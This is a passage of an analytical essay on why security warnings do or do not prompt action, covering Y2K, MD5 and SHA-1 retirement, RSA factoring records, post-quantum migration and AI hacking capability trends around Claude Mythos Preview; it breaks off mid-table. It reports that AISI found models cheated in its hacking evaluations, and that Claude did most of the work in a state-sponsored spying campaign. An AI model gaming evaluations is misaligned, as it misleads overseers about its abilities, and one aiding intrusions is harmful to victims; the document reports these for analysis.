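Lawson grants that hackers can knock out a power grid, but asks whether society would collapse if they did. He looks at what happened when infrastructure failed for other reasons. Military theorists in the 1920s expected bombing to paralyze industrial countries, but Britain, Germany and Italy all generated more electricity during the Second World War. In August 2003, a blackout cut power to 50 million people in the United States and Canada for two days. It cost between $4 billion and $10 billion, but few if any people died of it, and New Yorkers directed traffic themselves.

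This argument is convincing about collapse but much less so about ordinary damage. NotPetya cost about as much as the high estimate for the blackout, and losses that large are worth preventing even if society doesn't collapse. We also can't infer much from a two-day blackout about one that lasts a month.

Other scholars have reached similar conclusions by studying cyberattacks. In a book on the politics of cyber threats in the United States, Dunn Cavelty argued that the threats had reached the top of the political agenda despite being unsubstantiated. Maschmeyer and Dunn Cavelty (2022), in *Goodbye Cyberwar*, found that cyber operations in Ukraine had been too slow, weak or volatile to be of much strategic use. James Lewis wrote in CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (2020) that no catastrophic cyberattack had occurred despite 25 years of predictions.

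The critics have good grounds for saying that people exaggerated, but it is harder to establish why. *Cyber Pearl Harbor* puts most of the responsibility on government officials, whose claims the press repeated uncritically. Officials can gain budgets and powers from alarm, but they may also believe what they say. Lewis reports that somebody once asked a man who had written one of the first warnings, in the 1990s, why he had predicted a cyber Pearl Harbor that clearly wasn't going to happen. He replied that he had hoped to scare people into action. He exaggerated to improve security, apparently because he thought a sober warning would not work.

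The evidence about security companies is better. *A tale of two cybers* examined 629 public reports on targeted hacking that these companies issued between 2009 and 2018. The reports are free and serve largely to advertise the companies' paid services. Only 13% discussed attacks on civil society groups, such as activists and journalists, who can rarely afford those services, and only 4% made such attacks their main subject.

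This might only mean that hackers seldom target activists, so the study also examined the Russian group APT28. In one of the group's campaigns, 21% of the targets came from civil society, almost as many as the 24% from governments. Yet only 15 of the 57 company reports on APT28 mentioned civil society. According to the study, counting reports cannot prove a motive, and companies may also know most about the networks they are paid to protect. Whatever the reason, a policymaker who relied on these reports would get a distorted idea of who needs help.

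Alarm can also distract defenders from ordinary problems. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) argues that talk of doomsday draws attention away from ransomware and espionage, while basic protections remain unevenly used in Britain.

*Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* (Elze, 2026) makes much the same complaint about the reaction to Claude Mythos Preview. Elze, who works for the security consultancy TrustedSec, accepts that the model is very good at finding flaws and helping to write exploits, but he argues that the industry forgets how earlier alarms ended. In the heyday of exploit kits, criminals could rent software that broke into computers through their web browsers, and people thought that was unprecedented too. Then, as now, most organizations were failing to stop attacks that used stolen passwords, phishing emails and flaws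 they already knew about.

The critics' record is good so far, but it depends partly on conditions that can change. In 2020, Lewis argued mainly that most attackers lacked the skill and resources for a catastrophic attack, and that the few countries that had them feared retaliation. An AI model that makes exploits easier to write weakens the first point but not the second. Warnings may also have prevented some of the predicted damage by persuading electricity companies and others to protect themselves. Nobody can say how much, and the people who gave the warnings will tend to give high estimates.

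### What outlasts the attention

Some shocks have led to institutions that still operate. CERT followed the Morris worm, and the NATO center in Tallinn opened in 2008, the year after the attacks on Estonia. A participant recalled in Ethik und Militär (2019), a journal on military ethics, that the center needed three member countries to start and had seven. Estonia had first proposed the center in 2004, so the plan was ready when the attacks came, and it went ahead even though the attacks had done little harm.

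These responses needed only one burst of attention. An office with staff and a budget continues after the public loses interest, unless somebody decides to close it. Changes to the way software works also last. Microsoft switched on the Windows firewall by default in 2004, a year after the Blaster worm, and people who have never heard of Blaster still have the firewall. By contrast, installing patches by hand requires continued effort from thousands of administrators who have other work to do. This may be why Microsoft could change how it wrote software after 2001 while its customers, and even some of its own staff, still left servers vulnerable to Slammer.

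Elze's history supports this explanation. He argues that earlier waves of attacks subsided when changes to the underlying technology made them less profitable, and that attackers then moved on to whatever was still exposed. Software makers, for example, dropped browser plug-ins such as Flash and Java because they couldn't defend them. When criminals copied card numbers from the memory of retailers' checkout systems, chip cards and better encryption eventually made the stolen data much less useful.

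But such changes can be very slow. TJ Maxx's parent company disclosed a huge theft of card data in 2007, and thieves were still able to steal card data from Target in 2013. Elze is probably right that the technology adapts in the end, but criminals robbed companies in the meantime.

A response can last and still be misdirected. Lawson thought that cyber-doom scenarios helped bring about US Cyber Command, which he called the most significant American response to cyber threats up to 2011. He objected that most of what people called cyberwar was crime, espionage or political protest, and he doubted that a military command was the right remedy for these. He also feared that the command's offensive mission would encourage other countries to censor the internet and build their own cyber weapons.

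## The view that slow warnings work when they carry deadlines

Some people think the National Research Council's 1991 warning failed largely because it had no deadline. They believe defenders can deal with a danger years before it does harm, provided somebody sets a date after which doing nothing will have serious consequences. For example, a company that could put off a vague risk forever has a reason to act before the month when browsers will start rejecting its website.

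Some impressive cases support this view. Programmers repaired most of the world's important software before the year 2000, and most websites stopped using SHA-1, a weak algorithm, before anybody publicly broke it. MD5 is harder to explain on this view, because some companies kept using that very similar algorithm for twelve years after the first serious warning.

### The Year 2000 problem

Memory was expensive in the 1960s and 1970s, so programmers often stored a year as two digits. On January 1, 2000, a program like that would take "00" to mean 1900 and might calculate that somebody born in 1960 was minus 60 years old. The computer scientist Robert Bemer published a warning in 1971, but with the deadline still 29 years away, hardly anyone acted on it. Most organizations still hadn't started when the consultant Peter de Jager wrote an alarming article for the magazine *Computerworld* in 1993.

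In the second half of the 1990s, other people began to enforce the January 1, 2000 deadline. The US Securities and Exchange Commission told public companies to disclose how ready they were, and in 1998 it brought cases against dozens of brokerage firms that had not reported properly. Bank examiners checked banks, and banks questioned their business borrowers. A House subcommittee chairman gave each federal agency a letter grade. The White House budget office set an earlier deadline of March 31, 1999 for the government's most important systems, which left nine months to fix any that missed it. About 92% of those systems met the earlier deadline.

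The fault was also easy to test for. A programmer could set the clock forward on a copy of the system, and in the spring of 1999 hundreds of Wall Street firms did this together, simulating trades before and after the New Year. Very few security problems allow a test this clear. A company that has just spent a million dollars on security has no similar way to check whether it will prevent a future break-in.

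The Commerce Department put the total American cost at about $100 billion. Very little went wrong afterward. For several hours, the Pentagon could not use a system that processed spy satellite images. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results about the risk of Down syndrome.

People have argued ever since about whether the Y2K spending was necessary. The economist John Quiggin and other skeptics point out that Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less and had about as little trouble. Fewer than a third of American school systems said they were ready by September 1999, and an estimated 1.5 million small businesses did nothing, yet neither group reported a wave of failures. Defenders of the spending reply that the three countries relied less on computers, and that late starters could use corrected software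 that others had already paid for. While testing, programmers also found real faults, some of which would have stopped payments or payrolls.

Both sides are probably right about different systems. A bank with millions of lines of old code needed the work, while a school with a dozen PCs could have waited to see what broke. The sides disagree about whether the money was well spent, but nobody disputes that the deadline made people spend it. A deadline can prompt work that the danger doesn't justify, so work finished on time is weak evidence that a warning was correct.

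The year 2000 case also differs from most computer security problems because it had no attacker. Nobody could bring the deadline forward, and defenders knew exactly when they would find out whether they had succeeded.

### Hash functions and collisions

Cryptographers did not know when attacks would come. Two of their slow warnings concerned hash functions. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest, that acts as the file's fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different digest.

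Two different files with the same digest are called a collision. Collisions must exist because there are far more possible files than digests, so security depends on nobody being able to find one. For a digest of *n* bits, an attacker who tries files at random needs about 2^(*n*/2) attempts. That is 2^64 attempts for MD5, which has 128-bit digests, and 2^80 for SHA-1, which has 160-bit digests. Cryptographers call a hash function broken when somebody finds a collision with substantially less work than that.

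This matters because a digital signature covers a file's digest, not the file itself. An attacker who can make a harmless file and a harmful file with the same digest can ask somebody to sign the harmless one, then move the signature to the harmful one, where it is equally valid. The most valuable signatures to steal are those of certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites, because a browser that trusts an authority trusts every site the authority has signed for.

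### MD5 and SHA-1

The histories of the two functions are similar enough to compare.

| | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| First serious warning | 1996 | 2005 |
| First public collision | 2004 | February 2017 |
| Browser makers announce an end date | After a forgery in 2008 | 2013–2014 |
| Known use by attackers | Flame, found in 2012 | None publicly known |

In 1996 the cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found a collision in the main component of MD5. This was not a collision in the full function, but he and others advised people to start replacing MD5, and SHA-1 was already available. In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues presented collisions in the full function.

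Some certificate authorities still signed with MD5. In 2008 researchers collected about 30,000 website certificates and found that roughly 9,000 used MD5, nearly all of them from RapidSSL. The researchers used a cluster of about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to give a certificate they would buy from RapidSSL the same MD5 hash as one they had designed themselves. The second certificate let them act as a certificate authority and impersonate any website to any ordinary browser. They designed it to be useless to criminals and announced the attack on December 30.

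VeriSign, which owned RapidSSL, stopped signing with MD5 within hours, though twelve years had passed since Dobbertin's warning. It said it had already planned to finish phasing out MD5 by the end of January, so the forgery may have brought the change forward by only a month.

Even after the forgery, MD5 remained in use in systems that browser makers did not control. In May 2012 researchers found Flame, spyware that had infected computers mostly in the Middle East. Its developers had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft signature and disguise Flame as a Windows update. Microsoft had still been using MD5 in a licensing service for business customers. The attackers' method differed from any that academics had published, so somebody had been doing serious research on MD5 in secret.

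The warning about SHA-1 came in February 2005, when Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu showed how to find a collision in about 2^69 steps, roughly 2,000 times fewer than random search would need. NIST, the US agency that sets civilian cryptography standards, told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures by the end of 2010, but later extended the deadline to the end of 2013. In 2014, nine years after the warning, about nine in ten encrypted websites still used SHA-1.

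This changed when browser makers set dates. Microsoft announced in November 2013 that Windows would reject SHA-1 website certificates from 2017. In September 2014 Google said Chrome would start by warning about SHA-1 certificates that lasted into 2017. A website owner who bought a three-year certificate that autumn would see the warning within weeks, even though the 2017 deadline was more than two years away. Google said it wanted the web to move off SHA-1 before anybody demonstrated an attack.

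Certificate authorities agreed to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates by the start of 2016. By Mozilla's count, SHA-1's share of encrypted connections in Firefox fell from 3.5% to 0.8% during that year. Chrome dropped support in January 2017. Most websites did not need to do anything when researchers from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published the first SHA-1 collision on February 23, after using about 2^63 computations to produce two PDF files with the same digest.

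Mozilla let one certificate authority issue a few SHA-1 certificates after the deadline because thousands of payment terminals couldn't use anything newer. SHA-1 also remained in use outside the browser, where nobody had set a date. Soon after the 2017 announcement, somebody added the two PDFs to the WebKit browser project's code archive, and the archive's software stopped working properly because it used SHA-1 to tell files apart. NIST's final date for removing SHA-1 from federal use is the end of 2030.

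The comparison does not prove that deadlines alone explain the different outcomes. Breaking SHA-1 took far more computing, so defenders had longer. By 2014 browsers updated themselves, which gave their makers a power that nobody had in 1996. The people who set the SHA-1 dates had also lived through MD5 and Flame. Still, the web had a test and a replacement for both functions from the start. The largest difference is that browser makers announced in advance when websites still using SHA-1 would stop working.

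### 1,024-bit RSA and the records of September 2026

RSA, a widely used kind of encryption, relies on a public number that is the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who can factor the public number, or find those two primes, can read the messages. Longer numbers are harder to factor, and for many years the usual length was 1,024 bits.

Researchers warned about 1,024-bit keys by factoring ever longer numbers in public. Campus Technology's *Researchers Step Closer to Cracking RSA Encryption* (2007) describes a team that factored a 307-digit number, close to 1,024 bits long, in eleven months. The number had a special form that made it easier to factor than a real key, but researchers already called 1,024-bit keys the next hurdle. In December 2009 another team factored an ordinary 768-bit number and advised people to abandon 1,024-bit keys within three or four years. NIST and the certificate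 authorities set the deadline at the end of 2013. Browser makers then removed the old keys from their lists of trusted authorities.

Two factorizations in September 2026 were a late test of this advice. On September 3 Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number, breaking a record that had stood since February 2020 (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used the AI model Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors, or GPUs, and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That works out to about 1,100 GPUs running at once.

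Both used the number field sieve, the best public method for ordinary computers. Its running time for a number *N* grows roughly as exp(1.92 (ln *N*)^(1/3) (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)). By that formula, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, or around 900 GPU-years. A company with 10,000 suitable GPUs might need a month or so, although the last stage of the method requires a lot of memory and would probably slow it down. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis said many organizations with data-center GPUs could now attack 1,024-bit keys.

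RSA keys today are usually 2,048 bits long. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks factoring records, estimates that a key of this length is about 35 billion times harder to factor than the 896-bit number. It attributes the year's records to faster engineering, with no new mathematics.

In late September, TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reported a practical forgery against 1,024-bit keys. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make attacks on these keys cheaper (Kovacs, 2026, in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). These findings would have been a serious problem for websites if they had not moved off 1,024-bit keys more than a decade earlier.

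A broken key can be harmless once nobody trusts it. In *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, McPherrin (2026) went through old browsers and found a defunct Canadian authority whose 512-bit keys had shipped with Netscape in March 1999. He factored them on his desktop computer. In 1999, he could have used them to impersonate any website to people using that version of Netscape, but Netscape had removed the keys in 2002.

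Email is less well prepared than the web. Many companies sign their outgoing mail with RSA so that recipients can detect forgeries. The internet standard for these signatures, last tightened in 2018, requires keys of only 1,024 bits and recommends 2,048. Websites were given the same advice, but browser makers rejected shorter keys from a set date, and no mail provider did the same.

### The move to post-quantum encryption

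In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could quickly factor numbers of any length, which would break RSA encryption. His algorithm would also defeat elliptic-curve encryption, the main alternative to RSA. This was an unusual slow warning, because Shor proved that the attack would work on a machine that did not exist. Such a machine still barely exists, and the largest number that *Is RSA broken?* lists as factored by Shor's algorithm on real hardware is 21.

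Estimates of the size of quantum computer needed to break RSA encryption have fallen quickly, entirely because of better methods. In 2012 researchers thought that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take about a billion qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå lowered the estimate to 20 million in 2019, and Gidney lowered it to less than one million in 2025.

The danger also starts before the machine exists, since a spy agency can record encrypted messages now and read them later. Anything that has to stay secret until 2040 needs protection from whatever computers people build by then.

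NIST invited proposals for new algorithms in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. The long competition was useful because anyone who had rushed to install one candidate, SIKE, would have been worse off than before. NIST kept SIKE for further study in July 2022, and later that month two researchers broke it on an ordinary computer in about an hour.

The US government had meanwhile set 2035 as its target. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on the transition. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the order kept 2035 as the final date for federal agencies but gave the most important systems until 2030 to change how they exchange keys and until 2031 to change their signatures. (Key exchange keeps a conversation secret, while signatures prove who is speaking.) *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the order as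 moving the whole deadline to 2030. The first account is more likely to be correct, because the transition report that NIST published on October 27 has the same three dates (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

Other governments have set dates too. In *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, Ivezic (2026) counts milestones in 24 jurisdictions and finds that regulators keep choosing earlier dates. Google has set its own deadline of 2029.

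By late 2026 the easy half of the move to post-quantum cryptography, key exchange, was going well. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, said in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it handled already used post-quantum key exchange. Hardly any of those users had done anything, because Google had switched it on in Chrome and Cloudflare on its servers.

Signatures are harder to upgrade, since they involve certificate authorities, security chips and the code that starts up a device. In *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026), the research nonprofit MITRE found that vendors were shipping post-quantum key exchange while signatures lagged. NSA (2026) warns that some of these components may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so a device bought without quantum-resistant signatures could stay vulnerable for as long as it is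 used. From January 1, 2027, sellers of new equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, so the companies best placed to prevent the problem could lose sales if they delay.

The schedule changed again on December 2, when the NSA told operators of those systems to speed up immediately because AI companies had privately reported discoveries that affect some of the cryptography now in use. In a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA said there was no "immediate and widespread threat." *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST promised a more aggressive timetable the next day, when its previous one was 37 days old.

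Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current encryption. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are moving up their own switch from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. They have not said which algorithms are weak. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

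However, on November 30 Anthropic published a different result, a quantum attack on some of the lattice problems that underlie two of the new standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found that the attack would need vastly more computation against the standards themselves than older attacks that are already infeasible. The group recommends continuing the move, preferably with hybrids that combine algorithms based on different mathematics. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the NSA's haste because the new algorithms are all relatively young.

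### Did small breaks do the work?

People who think shocks drive changes in security can fairly object that none of these warnings was purely slow. Each came with small public failures, and those failures, rather than the warnings, may have persuaded people.

Slow warnings with deadlines can also include small, early failures. In 1997, a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its cash registers, which crashed whenever a customer paid with a credit card that expired in 2000. Each RSA factoring record was a small break of a shorter key. The clearest example is SHA-1. In 2015, some certificate authorities wanted to issue SHA-1 certificates for another year. That October, three researchers published a partial break and estimated that a full collision would cost only $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing. The authorities withdrew the proposal within days.

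Small breaks clearly helped, but the dates for retiring SHA-1 were already set when the partial break came in 2015, and that result saved a deadline that might otherwise have slipped. MD5 had no such deadline. Its collisions in 2004 were a much more complete break than the one for SHA-1, yet RapidSSL was still signing with MD5 in 2008. Small breaks seem to work best when somebody is defending a deadline and can cite them. A larger demonstration, such as the machine that cracked the DES cipher in 1998, may work without a deadline.

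The events of December 2026 are harder for supporters of deadlines to explain. After a discovery, Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own migrations forward by years, which they had not done in response to the 2030 deadline. But they had algorithms to migrate to only because NIST had spent eight years choosing and testing them, so the remedy was ready before the shock, as in Kingdon's account.

Soghoian worries about a rushed upgrade on the scale of the Year 2000 work but without the years of planning and testing, and notes that hurried changes can take important systems offline. If he is right, much of the value of a deadline is that it gives people time to make the change carefully, which a shock does not.

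### What a deadline needs

A deadline alone is not enough to make people act on a warning. Microsoft announced years ahead that it would stop patching Windows XP in April 2014, and anyone could buy a newer version. At the deadline, about a quarter of the world's desktop computers still ran XP, and the British government paid £5.5 million for another year of patches. The computers still worked the next day, so to most owners nothing seemed to have happened.

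The successful cases had a deadline and someone who had the power to enforce it and did. People could also test whether they had finished, they faced consequences if they missed the date, and a replacement was ready.

| Case | Date | Owner | Test | Penalty | Replacement ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 problem | Yes, and nobody could move it | Partly: regulators, auditors and budget officials | Yes | Yes: failure on the day, lawsuits | Yes, but many had to write their own |
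| MD5 on websites, 1996–2008 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| SHA-1 on websites, from 2013 | Yes: 2016 and 2017 | Yes: browser makers | Yes | Yes: warnings, then blocked sites | Yes |
| 1,024-bit RSA on websites | Yes: end of 2013 | Yes: browser makers and certificate authorities | Yes | Yes: loss of browsers' trust | Yes |
| Windows XP | Yes: April 2014 | Yes: Microsoft | Yes | Weak: no more patches | Yes, at a cost |
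| Post-quantum encryption | Yes, but officials are revising it | Partly: strong for US federal systems, weak elsewhere | Partly: old algorithms are hard to find in devices | Partly: lost government sales | Key exchange yes, signatures partly |

Six cases can't show how much each condition matters, especially because the date, the owner and the penalty tend to occur together. But MD5 stayed in use despite having a test and a replacement, and XP had every condition except a serious penalty. These cases suggest that the penalty is especially important, as is whether it falls on the person who has to do the work. Chrome's early warnings were so effective because they exposed website owners to a small part of the penalty two years early.

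The conditions also explain why this approach has worked better for algorithms than for ordinary software flaws. Cryptographers only have to tell people once to stop using SHA-1, and a handful of browser makers can enforce the change everywhere. New software flaws keep appearing, and for most of them no one can switch off the computers of people who haven't installed the patch. Governments can order their own agencies to patch by a set date, as the US government did again in 2026, but a small company that ignores the same flaw will usually face no penalty until someone breaks in.

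## The view that the jump is a trend noticed late

People who argue about shocks and deadlines usually assume that attackers sometimes become much more capable all at once. If most apparent jumps are steady trends that people noticed late, defenders learn little from a shock that they could not have learned earlier from a good graph.

AI hacking is a good test of this view because researchers had been measuring it for more than two years before the shock of April 2026.

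### What Anthropic announced

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes it as a general-purpose model whose hacking ability comes from its programming skill. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine.

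Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it expected the same abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would misuse them, and because it did not yet have safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs. It gave access to eleven large partners, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so they could start fixing their products first.

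Outsiders had reason to be suspicious, because a company that sells AI models benefits when people think its models are extraordinary, and at first nobody could check most of the claims. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that 99% of the flaws still had no patch, so Anthropic could not safely describe them. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of the details, which will let anyone check later that it had them in April.

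The UK government's AI Security Institute ran the first official test. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model was also the first to finish "The Last Ones," a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. But the network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper.

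### Two years of warnings

In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. More specific evidence followed:

- In April 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 could exploit 87% of a small set of known flaws when it had a description of each one.
- In November 2024, Google said that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a new, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a very widely used database program.
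- In April 2025, Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, told a large security conference that AI would soon be very good at writing exploits.
- In May 2025, the NCSC predicted that AI would further shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use by attackers.
- In August 2025, DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. The teams' automated systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real ones.
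- On November 13, 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to run a spying campaign.
- In December 2025, AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covered two years of tests, including tests of hacking.
- In February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model before Mythos, had found more than 500 exploitable flaws, some of them decades old.

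In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport uses the GPT-4 study (which he credits to IBM) and the 500 flaws to argue that Mythos improved on an existing ability rather than gaining a new one. He says people frightened by newspaper coverage tended to believe that AI hacking had appeared suddenly.

The spying campaign is the most interesting item on the list because it was a real attack. According to Digital Spirits' *Never let a Good Sputnik Moment go to Waste*, the hackers went after up to 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They chose the targets and approved the main decisions, while Claude did 80–90% of the work. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Digital Spirits complains that a month later the conversation had moved on and the US government had approved the sale of powerful AI chips to China, though the House of Representatives did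 hold a hearing.

An attack with real victims produced a few headlines and a hearing, while the announcement five months later of Mythos, a model that had harmed nobody, alarmed banks and regulators in several countries. This doesn't fit well with the view that shocks move security. The attack may have drawn less response because it relied on ordinary hacking tools and mostly failed. It also concerned 30 organizations, whereas every large software company learned from the Mythos announcement that its own products had security holes.

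The day after that announcement, Joyce wrote in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* (2026) that he had given his warning on stage, to reporters, and to "boards who politely nodded." He was describing his own foresight, so he may have remembered the boards as more passive than they were. But the press covered his talk in 2025, so his prediction is on record.

Not everyone noticed the trend late. Peter Swire, who teaches cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that a large fraction of professors in his field thought Mythos was "pretty much what was expected." Company boards had heard the same warnings, but these rarely included a number or a date, so a director could agree that AI would make attacks more common without changing next year's budget.

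### Time horizons

AISI had been tracking how long a hacking task AI models can complete. Its tasks include breaking into a website and working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each task. It timed real experts on over a third of them and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It then runs an AI model on all the tasks and calculates the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes, so it could usually do tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, however long the model itself needed.

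To find the trend, AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models at each date. If the horizon doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*T*) in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of *T*:

| Date of estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
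| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | 34-fold |

The February estimate describes growth since late 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. AISI, which was watching more closely than almost anyone, thus concluded in early 2026 that the fast trend had already been running for more than a year. Its estimate was internal, and a company planning from published figures might well have been using the slower estimate.

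Other groups found similar rates. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated that AI hacking ability had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Data from METR, a nonprofit that does the same kind of measurement for programming in general, imply a doubling every 4.2 months.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, then exceeded both of AISI's trends by a wide margin. The exact margin is unknown because the test has too few long tasks to measure it. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

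These figures are rough. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), because without the limit the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. It later found that raising such limits changes how fast progress appears. In July 2026, AISI also reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, which may have inflated some scores.

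Even so, the result counts against the strictest version of the trend view, because Mythos Preview was well above both of the trend lines AISI had drawn beforehand. A fair test has to use lines drawn in advance, since after any surprise somebody can usually find a graph on which it looks ordinary.

### The argument over the graph

Many people argued the opposite, also from a graph. Marcus wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the model was "incrementally better than previous recent models" and not a breakthrough. The graph supporting this claim uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 tests of AI ability into one score, and shows Mythos Preview on the existing trend.

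The graph seems to come from the writer Ramez Naam, whom a reader credits in a comment on Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, had no official score for Mythos, which the public couldn't use. Anthropic had published scores on its own version of the index, so Naam converted those to Epoch's scale. This put Mythos at about 161, and Todd was told that even this was slightly too high.

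Anthropic's version of the graph showed a sharp upward break, which Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* took as a sign that AI progress might be speeding up. Todd also read it as about six months of progress in two. But Anthropic's graph included only Anthropic's models, while Naam's conversion made it possible to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. Todd suggests that Anthropic may have been behind and caught up. In that case, Anthropic's scores jumped while the industry as a whole progressed at its usual pace.

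Naam's graph is good evidence against the claim that AI in general had suddenly sped up. Any general speed-up probably came much earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024, two years before the Mythos announcement. But a model can be on trend across 37 tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge and still be far ahead at hacking, so the graph doesn't show whether hacking ability had jumped, which was what worried defenders.

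Two analyses focused on hacking tests seem to contradict each other. In May 2026, Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* pooled the public results and put Mythos Preview less than a month ahead of trend. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* put it about seven months ahead.

| Analysis | What it measured | Mythos Preview compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Naam's conversion | General ability, all companies | About on trend |
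| Anthropic's own index | General ability, Anthropic's models | About 6 months of progress in 2 |
| Point Estimate | Hacking tests available in May | 0.75 months ahead |
| Epoch AI | About 15 hacking tests available in June | 7 months ahead (probably 3–13) |

Epoch AI explains most of the difference. AISI and Microsoft ran their first tests on an early version of Mythos Preview, and the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. When AISI tested a newer version, it finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a harder simulation, which no earlier model had finished, in three of ten. Models were also scoring so close to the maximum on several older tests that those tests could no longer separate a good model from a better one. Harder tests came out between the two analyses.

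Epoch AI's figure is therefore the better one, though it mostly concerns writing exploits. Epoch AI found no good evidence of a similar jump in finding flaws. Companies reported far more flaws after April, but they had also started spending far more money looking for them. In curl, a data-transfer program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

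Skeptics also point to an experiment by the security startup AISLE, in which small, cheap models recognized some of the flaws that Anthropic had advertised. AISLE gave the models the faulty code directly, often with a hint, so their task was much easier than finding it among millions of lines. Newport counts this experiment as two findings, but one of his readers pointed out that the second source was only quoting the first. Still, the 500 flaws that Opus 4.6 found are hard to dismiss, and finding flaws looks like a trend that most people noticed late.

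### How a smooth curve crosses a threshold

An attack is useful to the attacker only if it works from beginning to end. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like AISI's simulation, and a model has the same chance *p* of getting each step right. The model's chance of finishing is then *p*^32.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
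| 99% | 72% |

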